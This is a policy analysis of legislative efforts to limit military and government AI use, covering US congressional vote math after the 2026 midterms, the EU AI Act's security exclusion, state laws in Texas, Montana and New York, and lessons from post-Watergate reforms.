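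Supporters of limits would be in a better position on the next attempt. Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's AI text, is in line to chair the committee that drafts that text. His House counterpart would be Adam Smith of Washington, who has said that oversight of the Pentagon will be his members' top priority. They would begin work on the fiscal 2028 bill when the president sends his budget request, due in early February 2027. Some Democrats may therefore prefer to give up this year's text. The risk is that Trump would be less likely to sign a stronger text written by Democrats than a mild one that Republicans had already accepted.

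### Counting votes in the next Congress

By 12 November, with several races uncalled, Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats, counting the independents who sit with them. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska later raised the Senate total to 56 (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), and a recount in Minnesota on 3 December brought the House total to 260. Two Louisiana seats remain open until runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favoured in both (CNA, *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*).

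| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The table assumes that no Democrat defects. An override would need the votes of about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators, so the Senate is the harder chamber. Republican absences would help a little, because the two-thirds rule counts only members who vote. If five Republican senators were absent and the other 95 senators voted, the threshold would fall to 64, and Democrats would need eight Republicans instead of eleven.

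Supporters could realistically win the four Republican votes needed for cloture, and a Democratic majority could avoid needing them by abolishing the 60-vote rule. Abolishing the rule would not prevent a veto, however, so the president's signature matters much more than the filibuster.

The best precedent for overriding a veto is the fiscal 2021 NDAA. Trump vetoed it, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Congress also overrode Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution in 1973. But the NDAA votes came in the last weeks of Trump's first term, and members were defending a whole defense bill that they wanted. It would be optimistic to expect eleven Republican senators to vote for a free-standing limit on AI while a president of their own party still has two years to serve.

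Trading is the more promising method. A president needs Congress to pass funding, so Congress can demand a limit in return, as the negotiations over Iran show. Democrats led by Senator Tammy Duckworth proposed to bar money for offensive operations against Iran, with exceptions for self-defense, evacuations and operations that Congress authorizes. In exchange, the Pentagon would get money to replace the munitions it had used. An earlier version, offered as an amendment to the NDAA, had failed along party lines. In December, Thune and other Senate Republicans were reportedly becoming more open to the trade.

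Republicans came round because the war was unpopular in the polls, many of them blamed it for their losses in November, and they wanted the munitions money. Fear of what a Democratic president might do was not the reason. Even so, Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said he would not agree to any restriction that Trump opposed. Coons worried that the president's constitutional power to defend the country would make any such limit hard to enforce.

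A condition on funding also lasts only as long as the funding. The package under discussion in December would run into late March, so Congress would have to renew any AI limit attached to it in the spring. The NDAA can include permanent law, so it is the better place for a limit that has to outlast this government.

### Public opinion, lobbying and party loyalty

Some members of both parties are uneasy about military AI. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force cadets in May to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war, and the admiral who leads US special operations has called for using AI carefully. Pope Leo XIV has said that entrusting lethal decisions to AI is not permissible, and a coalition of faith leaders asked Congress in April to require meaningful human control.

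Public feeling of this kind rarely changes votes in Congress unless it also threatens members' seats, as the Iran war did. CNA attributes the Democratic gains to the cost of living and the war, and a senator who reads the results that way has little reason to fear that voters will punish opposition to a rule on autonomous weapons. Surveillance of Americans may have more potential as an issue, since voters can imagine themselves as the targets, and a scandal would do more than a poll to help a limit pass.

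Companies have conflicting interests in limiting government AI use. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that after its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Those suppliers have a commercial interest in not antagonizing the Pentagon. Yet a law that binds every supplier equally could suit a company that wants limits but fears losing contracts to competitors that don't insist on them. Defense contractors have a separate reason to dislike the Senate's draft, which would restrict their share buybacks and dividends.

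Technology companies also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee, opposes candidates who favour strict AI regulation. It has more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The two groups mainly disagree about rules for AI companies, so their effect on a bill about the Pentagon is probably indirect. A member who expects either group to spend against them in a primary may avoid all AI bills.

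Party loyalty is probably the largest obstacle. Almost all the sponsors of the Senate bills were Democrats, and they wrote the bills in response to a fight between a Republican administration and a company that many Democrats had publicly praised. A Republican who agreed with the bills could still see voting for them as voting against the president. The Senate committee avoided this problem by settling the matter in the base text, so there was no separate vote on AI that anyone could use in a campaign.

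### The case against these limits

The Pentagon first responded to Slotkin's bill by calling it unnecessary, saying that it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is already illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. This objection has some merit, since duplicate rules can create confusion about which one governs, and a new ban on conduct that is already unlawful may add little deterrence. But Trump ordered a revision of the directive on autonomous weapons less than three months later, and a department that already complies with a rule loses very little when Congress makes it law.

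Speed is the more serious objection. A missile or a swarm of drones can arrive faster than a person can approve each shot, and jamming may cut the link between a weapon and its operator. Hegseth argues that the military must adopt AI quickly and without constraints that rule out lawful uses. Slotkin agrees that the United States has to win the AI race against China. Sponsors have accepted a narrow version of the speed objection by exempting missile defense, but any such exemption raises the question of what else counts as defense. Coons and Reed reply that oversight is "not a brake on adoption" and makes confident adoption possible. That seems right for testing and record-keeping, but less obviously right for a human veto on every engagement.

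Statutes also become outdated. If machines one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than tired people do, a law requiring human authorization could lead to avoidable deaths, and Congress might take years to amend it. The Coons-Reed bill tried to address this by easing its requirement once systems are reliable enough, but the Pentagon would presumably decide whether its own systems meet that standard.

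Human oversight may also do less than its supporters hope. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation because they assume it has more information than they do. During the war with Iran, a missile strike on a school killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker has argued that Maven, the military's targeting system, selected the school based on old information that people had failed to update. If he is right, human oversight did not prevent the strike, but better records and a duty to check them might have.

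Nearly all of these objections are about fighting foreign enemies. They have much less force against a rule that the military may not use AI to watch citizens in the United States, where there is no incoming missile and there is time to get a warrant from a judge. The commander-in-chief argument that troubles Coons over Iran is also weaker there. The domestic limits therefore have the best case on the merits and matter most for preventing a seizure of power, but the Senate committee left them vaguest.

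## Limits on government AI use already enacted in Europe and the US states

The European Union and several US states already had laws on how their own authorities may use AI while Congress was still bargaining over its defense bill. Some of these laws passed almost unanimously, even though they bind the governments' own police. Almost none of them cover the armed forces or the intelligence services.

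### What the EU forbids public authorities to do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies directly in all 27 member states. It needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. So the governments were negotiating limits on their own police, and enough of them together could have blocked the law.

Article 5 of the act lists forbidden uses of AI, and these bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Several of them bind public authorities:

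- Authorities may not score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treat them worse in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did.
- Police may scan faces in public places in real time only to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in 16 listed types of crime. The member state must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start first and ask within a day.
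- Nobody may use faces or other bodily data to infer a person's political opinions, religion, race or sexual orientation.
- Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of that person.

The bans in the EU AI Act have wide exceptions. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) is based on an analysis of more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The ban on software that reads people's emotions covers workplaces and schools but not police or border authorities, and the ban on inferring political opinions has an exception for law enforcement. In November 2023, France wrote that it was "very important" to be able to search for someone wearing a religious or political badge who was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. A government that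 calls its opponents extremists could make wide use of that exception.

National authorities enforce the act, and each member state decides how far those authorities may fine public bodies. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight mostly starts after a violation, and that the people affected often lack the means to complain or don't trust that anyone will listen.

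The EU amended the act in 2026 and left these bans in place. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reported in May that negotiators had added a ban on apps that create nude images of people without their consent. The amendments also postponed until December 2027 the act's duties on high-risk systems, which include many police tools.

### The security exclusion and who demanded it

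Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a contractor. An intelligence service could therefore build a social scoring system without breaching the act, as long as it used the system only for those purposes.

The European Commission's original April 2021 proposal excluded only military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the Council later that year, added a justification for the exclusion to its compromise text. ECNL (2022), a European civil society organisation, pointed out that the EU treaties seem to distinguish military matters from defence, so each added word could widen the exclusion.

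The governments then added defence and national security to the exclusions. At the ambassadors' meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes that Maggiore and colleagues obtained. The governments settled the Council's negotiating position, including the wider exclusion, the same day. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributed the wider exclusion to "the will of a number of Member States". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

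Parliament resisted until the last round of talks in December 2023. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, wanted a deal before the European elections and before Viktor Orbán's Hungary took over the presidency in mid-2024. One official recalled that negotiators turned to the prohibitions at six in the morning, exhausted after talking all night. They settled the text late on 8 December, and Agence Europe judged that the Council had the upper hand on security. Someone on Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that this had been one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

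The governments also had a legal argument for exempting national security. The EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state, so an act that regulated intelligence services would have invited a court challenge. But the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that provision narrowly. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, cites rulings from 2020 and 2022 on telephone data, under which private companies that help with national security remain subject to EU law and governments must justify relying on the exception. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work and is still covered by the act.

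Observers disagree about how much the national security exclusion matters. Maggiore and colleagues say that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on protests. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker thinks the exemptions will have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Ekker is probably right about countries with working courts. The exclusion is more dangerous under a hostile executive, because the government initially decides what counts as national security and a court might need years to correct it.

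### The Council of Europe's convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted what CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty comes closer than the AI Act to addressing seizures of power, because it requires its parties to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence.

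National defence is outside the treaty, however, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Many of the same governments negotiated the EU's AI Act, and EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) warned, while both texts were still being negotiated, that their exclusions would together leave a huge gap. The treaty's exclusion is somewhat narrower than the EU's. Security activities must still comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions, so a government that used its intelligence service's AI against the legislature could not properly claim the exemption. Enforcement is weak, though, because the treaty relies on a conference of the parties to monitor it and creates no court where a citizen could bring a case.

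The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Ukraine. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, after its Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of more than three months. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027. The US could ratify only with the consent of two thirds of the senators voting.

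### Texas, Montana and New York

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. It passed the House by 146 votes to 3 and the Senate by 31 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121 to 17 (LegiScan, *TX HB149*, 2025). The campaign group TCAI described the bill that first passed the House as a revised version that "focuses on state agencies".

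The act bars state and local bodies from social scoring, in wording close to the EU's, but only if they intend to assign a score. It also forbids them to use AI to identify a particular person from biometric data without consent, or from images gathered online, if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has. The definition of biometric data excludes photographs, videos and anything generated from them, so the ban on using biometric data appears not to cover matching faces from street cameras.

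Only the Texas attorney general can sue over a breach of the act, after giving the offender 60 days to fix the problem. Texans elect the attorney general separately from the governor, which gives the office some independence. But the attorney general also defends state agencies in court, and a fine on an agency would mostly move money within the state's budget.

Montana's *HB 178* (2025) prohibits AI surveillance of public spaces except to find a missing, endangered or wanted person, or as the state's existing law on facial surveillance allows. It also bans using AI to manipulate people, to classify them in ways that result in unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact, or for "a malicious purpose". If an AI recommendation could affect someone's rights, a trained official with the power to reject it must review it. The act covers state officers as well as agencies, so it applies to the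 governor. It does not specify who enforces it and sets no penalty, so a resident who wanted to stop a violation would have to sue under some other law.

Montana's Republicans limited their own executive while holding both chambers and the governorship. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) records a Senate vote of 50 to 0 and a final House vote of 96 to 3. Ten of the eleven House members who had voted against an earlier version were Democrats. The limits probably passed because they seemed to sacrifice little, as few of Montana's agencies were using the powers they gave up. Political insurance is a poor explanation, since the majority had little reason to expect defeat.

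New York twice enacted more demanding procedures and repealed them before any agency had to follow them. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, traces the sequence in *New York's LOADinG Act*. The original act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, required state agencies to have humans review certain automated decisions and to assess the effects of their systems. These rules were due to take effect a year later, but in February 2025 the legislature replaced them with a public inventory of the state's AI systems and a list of the software that agencies use for hiring and other staff decisions. In December 2025 a second act restored much of the original and extended it to every government agency in the state, but another amendment removed the restored rules in February 2026.

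Both repeals were chapter amendments, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders privately agree to revise it. This gave the governor a chance to bargain away limits on the executive branch, which the governor heads. The delayed start dates made repeal easier, because no agency, court or member of the public had begun to rely on the rules.

Every revision kept the protections for public employees. Agencies may not use AI in ways that cause staff to lose their jobs, or transfer employees' existing duties to it, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) extended this to counties, cities, towns and villages. The Manhattan Institute objects that such rules prevent almost any gain in productivity, and this is a serious drawback for routine paperwork. But the rules also preserve, almost by accident, part of the human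 check on unlawful orders that automation would remove.

Unions lobbied for these protections and can invoke them. No comparable organisation defended the review rules for the public in the private negotiations, which may be why only the job rules lasted, although there is too little record of the talks to be sure. The legislature dropped a ban on giving future duties to AI, so a new surveillance unit could rely on software from the start. The current job protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews them.

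### Whether Washington can block the states

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That November, Republicans tried to add preemption to the defense bill but lacked the votes.

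Later versions of the moratorium exempted "generally applicable" laws. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that laws that single out AI do not qualify, but that nobody knows how courts would treat harder cases. Montana's act singles out AI, so the exemption would not protect it.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a preemption bill. But it instructed those officials not to propose preempting states' rules on their own governments' purchase and use of AI. That instruction doesn't bind Congress, and Trump could withdraw it. Still, it suggests that the order mainly targets rules for companies.

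The Constitution also protects state limits on state agencies. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that Missouri could bar its own cities from offering telecommunications services, even though a federal law forbade states to bar "any entity" from doing so, because Congress had not clearly said that the law applied to a state's own subdivisions. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court ruled that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, and that federal law can preempt state law only by regulating private actors. A federal law forbidding states to restrict their own police would probably fail that test.

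Congress can more easily weaken state limits by attaching conditions to federal funding. The Senate's version of the moratorium on state AI laws tied compliance to broadband funding, and a state might repeal its own limits to qualify for a grant. States can also block local limits. The Texas act overrides every local rule on the use of AI, which appears to stop city councils from setting stricter limits for their own police.

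### Who is bound and who is exempt

These laws bind police forces, welfare offices and local governments, though often loosely. They mostly leave out the armed forces and intelligence services, partly because neither the EU nor a US state has much legal power over those services. But EU member governments also wanted such exclusions, and they widened the Commission's proposed military exclusion to cover national security.

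The National Guard is a part-time force that answers to the governor unless the president calls it into federal service. It appears to fit the definition of a government body in both the Texas and Montana acts, and neither act exempts the military. If the Montana act does cover the Guard, a governor who sent it to watch a protest with AI would be breaking state law. This protection would end once the president took command, when it would be most needed against a national seizure of power.

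Limits on police also do more against executive aggrandizement than the exemptions suggest, because a leader pursuing it mostly needs police, prosecutors and tax officials, and may never need the army. Montana's ban on surveillance of public spaces would hinder such a leader at the state level, but no state law of this kind restricts the FBI or the IRS.

Courts and legislatures have sometimes bound intelligence services as well. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect basic rights even when it monitors foreigners abroad, and parliament rewrote the law governing the service the following year. The US Congress went further in 1978, without a court requiring it to act, and made intelligence agencies get warrants for much of their wiretapping inside the country, but only after investigators had exposed years of spying on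 Americans.

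## Scandal as an opening: the laws passed after Watergate

The 1978 wiretapping law came near the end of a series of laws limiting US presidents. Congress began passing them in November 1973, while investigators were exposing abuses by President Richard Nixon, and continued after a second set of inquiries, this time into the intelligence agencies. These laws still govern how presidents go to war, withhold money and declare emergencies, so there are now fifty years of evidence on how well such limits work when presidents resist them.

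### What Congress passed

Men working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in June 1972. *Lessons From Watergate* (Berger and Tausanovitch, 2018) lists other abuses that the inquiries uncovered, including illegal campaign money, spying on opponents, attempts to use private tax records against them, and military operations in Cambodia that the government had denied. Nixon resigned in August 1974. That December the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. In January 1975 the Senate created a committee under Frank Church of Idaho, which documented extensive domestic surveillance by the FBI and CIA.

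These were the main limits on the executive branch:

| Law | Enacted | House vote | Senate vote | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | 7 Nov 1973 | 284–135 | 75–18 | Nixon vetoed, Congress overrode |
| Impoundment Control Act | 12 July 1974 | 401–6 | 75–0 | Nixon signed |
| Freedom of Information Act amendments | 21 Nov 1974 | 371–31 | 65–27 | Ford vetoed, Congress overrode |
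| National Emergencies Act | 14 Sept 1976 | 388–5 | Voice vote | Ford signed |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | 25 Oct 1978 | 246–128 | 95–1 | Carter signed |

For the last two laws, the votes are those on each chamber's first version of the bill. Congress also passed the Privacy Act, created inspectors general in agencies and provided for independent prosecutors.

### Why the laws passed

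In 1973, Congress failed in every attempt to override a Nixon veto until the War Powers Resolution. Nixon vetoed the resolution on 24 October, four days after the Saturday Night Massacre, and Congress overrode him two weeks later. Democrats controlled both chambers but needed Republican votes to reach two-thirds. The House override required 280 votes, and 198 Democrats and 86 Republicans supported it. In the Senate, Republicans voted 25 to 15 to override.

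The War Powers Resolution came mainly from anger about Vietnam. Senators had been promoting war powers bills since 1970, and both chambers had already debated the idea at length. Nixon's disgrace over Watergate gave supporters the votes to pass it.

The elections of November 1974 then gave Democrats 291 House seats, one more than they needed to override a veto if every member voted. Gerald Ford, who had not been elected as president or vice president, had lost much of his popularity by pardoning Nixon. Jimmy Carter ran as an outsider in 1976, when public distrust of government was high, and signed the laws of 1978 even though they bound his own administration. Political insurance explains little of this, because Democrats had held both chambers for almost twenty years and the early laws limited a Republican president.

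Enthusiasm for reform faded quickly, however. In *Chuck Ludlam on the Watergate Reform Bill*, an excerpt from a U.S. Senate oral history, Ludlam, who helped draft the Ethics in Government Act, recalls that it took 46 months to enact. The Senate passed a first version by 91 to 5 in July 1976, but it died at the end of that Congress. Ludlam says that nobody in Congress or the executive branch wanted the reforms, and he credits staff who knew that members would have to vote for the bill once it reached the floor. He was one of those staff and may exaggerate their role, but the lopsided votes fit his account, which suggests that opponents of a popular reform do better by keeping it off the schedule than by voting against it.

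### The War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. If Congress does not authorize the operation, the president must end it within 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer. Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers and does not go to the president.

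Every president since 1973 has considered the law's central provisions unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. Presidents have also avoided its 60-day deadline through their interpretation of the word "hostilities". In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not qualify, partly because American forces faced so little danger. In 2026 the Trump administration said that hostilities with Iran, which began on 28 February, had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, well before the deadline. It notified Congress in July that military action had restarted, and a new 60-day period began.

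On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 to approve a House resolution to end the Iran war. This was the first time both chambers had ordered a withdrawal under the 1973 law (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force and had passed only because two Republicans were absent. The legal scholar Scott Anderson told Zengerle that it was unclear who would have standing to sue, meaning enough of a personal stake for a court to hear the case.

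The political pressure did not last either. A day after the June vote, key Republicans had a contentious meeting with Trump and switched sides on a related measure, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. Later resolutions failed 49 to 50 in September and 48 to 51 on 19 November. Senator Thom Tillis returned to the president's side in the November vote, according to Frudd's *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* (2026).

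*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl 2026) describes a minimal reporting framework. The reports are somewhat useful, and so is the fast-track procedure, which let Democrats force more than a dozen votes on Iran while they were in the minority. Those votes helped make the war a problem for Republicans and probably made the December trade over its funding more likely. But the president's lawyers decide when the 60 days begin, and a limit on military AI would have the same weakness if the Pentagon could decide what counted as "surveillance" or "autonomous". An event that outsiders can observe, such as the signing of a contract or the first search of a database, would make a better trigger.

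### The legislative veto and the 2019 border emergency

The concurrent resolution in the War Powers Resolution is a legislative veto. Congress wrote such vetoes into many laws, giving the executive a power while keeping the right to cancel its use without the president's consent. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. In 1975 the House alone used a legislative veto to reverse that decision.

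The Court ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. It reasoned that Congress is legislating when it changes a person's legal rights, so the measure must pass both chambers and go to the president to be signed or vetoed. Justice Byron White, dissenting, counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes and argued that Congress would now have to choose between refusing to delegate power and delegating it without a check. Two weeks later the Court extended the ruling to vetoes that required both chambers. It has never ruled on the War Powers Resolution itself.

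The *Chadha* decision weakened the National Emergencies Act more. Declaring a national emergency lets a president use special powers scattered through many statutes. When senators reviewed these powers in the early 1970s, they found four emergencies still in effect, the oldest declared by Franklin Roosevelt during the 1933 banking crisis. Under the 1976 act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress could originally end one at any time by concurrent resolution. In 1985, after *Chadha*, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

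In February 2019 Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, about a quarter of what he wanted. He declared a national emergency, which gave him access to military construction funds. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Under the original act, those votes would have ended it. Instead Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of an override. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, Trump vetoed it too, and the Senate's override attempt failed 53 to 36, seven votes short.

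So a president now needs the support of only 34 senators to keep an emergency going, rather than a majority of either chamber. The annual renewal is no obstacle because the president does it alone. Carter's emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, was still in force more than 45 years later.

Congress repaired reforms damaged by court rulings faster while the memory of Watergate was fresh. In January 1976 the Supreme Court rejected the method for appointing members of the new election commission, and Ford signed a repaired law on 11 May, according to ProQuest's *94th Congress*. After *Chadha*, Congress took two years to repair the emergencies act, and then accepted a version that favoured the president.

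An emergency exception in an AI law would let the president suspend the law. Drafters could limit this by having the exception expire after a few weeks unless Congress votes to extend it. The law would then apply again if Congress were deadlocked or too frightened to vote.

### The Impoundment Control Act

Nixon refused to spend tens of billions of dollars that Congress had provided. Affected parties sued, and every court that decided such a case on its merits ruled against him, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *"Pocket Rescissions" Are Illegal*. The Impoundment Control Act then required presidents to ask Congress before canceling funds. They may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request, and must release it if Congress does not agree. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reports violations, and its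 head, the comptroller general, can sue.

The act worked reasonably well for decades, mostly because administrations accepted it. But Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, has argued that it is unconstitutional, and the White House has rejected the GAO's findings as partisan. One agency, which funds museums and libraries, did not answer the auditors' questions, so they relied on court records, public data and the agency's website, according to GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025).

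The administration also found a gap in the timetable. Much federal funding expires on 30 September, so if a president asks to cancel it in late August or September, the money can lapse before the 45 days are over. This is called a pocket rescission. Vought's office points out that the act expressly bars deferrals, another kind of withholding, from continuing into the next fiscal year, but has no such rule for proposed cancellations. The GAO answers that this would let a president repeal spending laws without Congress, much as the Line Item Veto Act of 1996 did before the Supreme Court struck it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* sets out both positions. The GAO has the better argument, because otherwise a president could cancel funding just by choosing when to send the request.

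Winning that argument achieves little if nobody can get a court to enforce it. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled two to one, in a case about frozen foreign aid, that only the GAO could sue under the act. The Supreme Court took a similar preliminary view on 26 September, letting the administration withhold about $4 billion from aid groups four days before the money expired. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the recipients would lose the money "for all time".

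The GAO has repeatedly found violations since 2025 but had not sued by early October 2026. The office has had only an acting head, and Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, thinks that person is wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. The White House was reported on 8 October to be considering Vought's deputy for the post, according to fedbudgetguy, a newsletter that compiles press coverage of the disputes. The president nominates the comptroller general, so a hostile executive can try to choose the person who would sue it.

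Trump used the same method again in September 2026, for $810 million. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators tried to ban requests made within 90 days of a funding deadline, but a Republican blocked them. Some Republicans, such as Collins, have also objected to the method. Spending laws passed earlier that year included dozens of restrictions on withholding, though Vought's office promptly announced that none of its powers had been compromised.

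Lawsuits under other laws have been more successful. On 13 October 2026 a California judge halted a reorganization of the Agriculture Department because the department's spending laws forbade spending money on it. Those laws also let the department go ahead if two congressional committees approved. According to National Law Review's *District Court Stays Planned USDA Reorganization* (2026), the judge held this exception unconstitutional for essentially the reason given in *Chadha*. But the ban remained, so the ruling left the executive with less freedom. Similarly, in 1987 an appeals court held that presidents could not keep the power to defer spending for policy reasons once the legislative veto attached to it was struck down.

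A statute that lets agencies use an AI tool subject to a check should therefore make the permission depend on the check, so that if a court strikes down the check, the permission ends too. It should also expressly allow the people harmed to sue. The Impoundment Control Act included language leaving other parties' claims unaffected, and Kagan relied on it, but the majority was not persuaded. Nixon's opponents had won impoundment cases before the act existed.

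### The wiretapping law as a slower success

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) nearly four years after the first revelations. The Ford administration helped draft a bill in 1976, which failed, and Congress took up the subject again with Carter's support. Intelligence officials had a reason to cooperate, because the law was unclear. In 1972 the Supreme Court had required warrants for wiretapping in domestic security cases but had not decided whether they were required for foreign agents, so officials and telephone companies risked lawsuits if they wrongly assumed they didn't need one.

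FISA gave intelligence agencies a lawful procedure for surveillance. The government applies to a special court and shows probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The court sits in secret and hears only the government's side, a concession needed to reach agreement. A limit on AI surveillance may need a similar trade, in which agencies accept warrants and logs in return for clear permission to use the tools against real threats.

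Harvard Law Today's *Watergate era reforms 50 years later*, a 2022 interview with law professor Jack Goldsmith, counts the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) among the most important or durable reforms. But after the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized wiretapping without warrants from the court that FISA created. He changed the programme in 2004 after senior Justice Department officials, including Goldsmith, prepared to resign. Officials who were willing to resign did more to enforce FISA in those years than the court did. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress legalized much of what Bush had done.

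### Two bills after Trump's first term

Goldsmith and the former White House counsel Bob Bauer had proposed dozens of new limits on presidents. When Goldsmith gave the interview, Congress had put most of them into bills but enacted none. The most ambitious bill was the Protecting Our Democracy Act, sponsored by then-Representative Adam Schiff. Its subjects included pardons, congressional subpoenas, foreign payments to presidents and inspectors general. It would also have tightened the rules on impoundment and ended emergencies that Congress did not approve. The House passed it on 9 December 2021 by 220 to 208, with one Republican vote, but the Senate never voted on it.

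The Electoral Count Reform Act became law a year later. It amended the 1887 law on counting presidential electors' votes, whose vagueness Trump's supporters had tried to exploit on 6 January 2021. The new act made clear that the vice president's role in the count is ceremonial, and it raised the number of members needed to object to a state's votes from one in each chamber to a fifth of each. Collins and the Democrat Joe Manchin introduced it in July 2022. It had 39 Senate cosponsors, 16 of them Republicans, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Congress Updates the Electoral Count Act*, and both party leaders supported it. Congress passed it that December as part of a spending bill, by 68 to 29 in the Senate and 225 to 201 in the House.

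Schiff's bill and the Electoral Count Reform Act both responded to Trump's presidency, so the exposure of abuse does not explain why only the second passed. Schiff's bill contained so many provisions that almost every Republican could find something to oppose, and supporting it meant endorsing a judgment against Trump. It would also have restrained a sitting president, and Goldsmith complained that the Biden administration had done practically nothing on reform. The Electoral Count Reform Act took very little power from anyone in office. Political insurance also fits this case well, because Republicans could see that a Democratic vice president, Kamala Harris, would preside over the count in January 2025, while nobody knew who would win the election.

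The Electoral Count Reform Act may be open to challenge because Congress passed it as part of a spending bill. On 20 November 2026, in *Texas v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court ruled that the House had passed that bill unconstitutionally because it counted absent members as present (Wilson 2026). The court blocked only a law on pregnant workers in the same bill, and only for Texas, but a losing candidate could use the same reasoning to argue that the 1887 rules still apply. The Supreme Court may reverse the decision. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the reform again before the 2028 election.

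### Whether 2026 is a similar opening

Some of the conditions of 1974 have returned. Trump's approval ratings fell to all-time lows before the midterms (Hindustan Times, *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority*, 2026), and his party lost both chambers. Draft legislation also exists in the bills on military AI that followed the Anthropic dispute.

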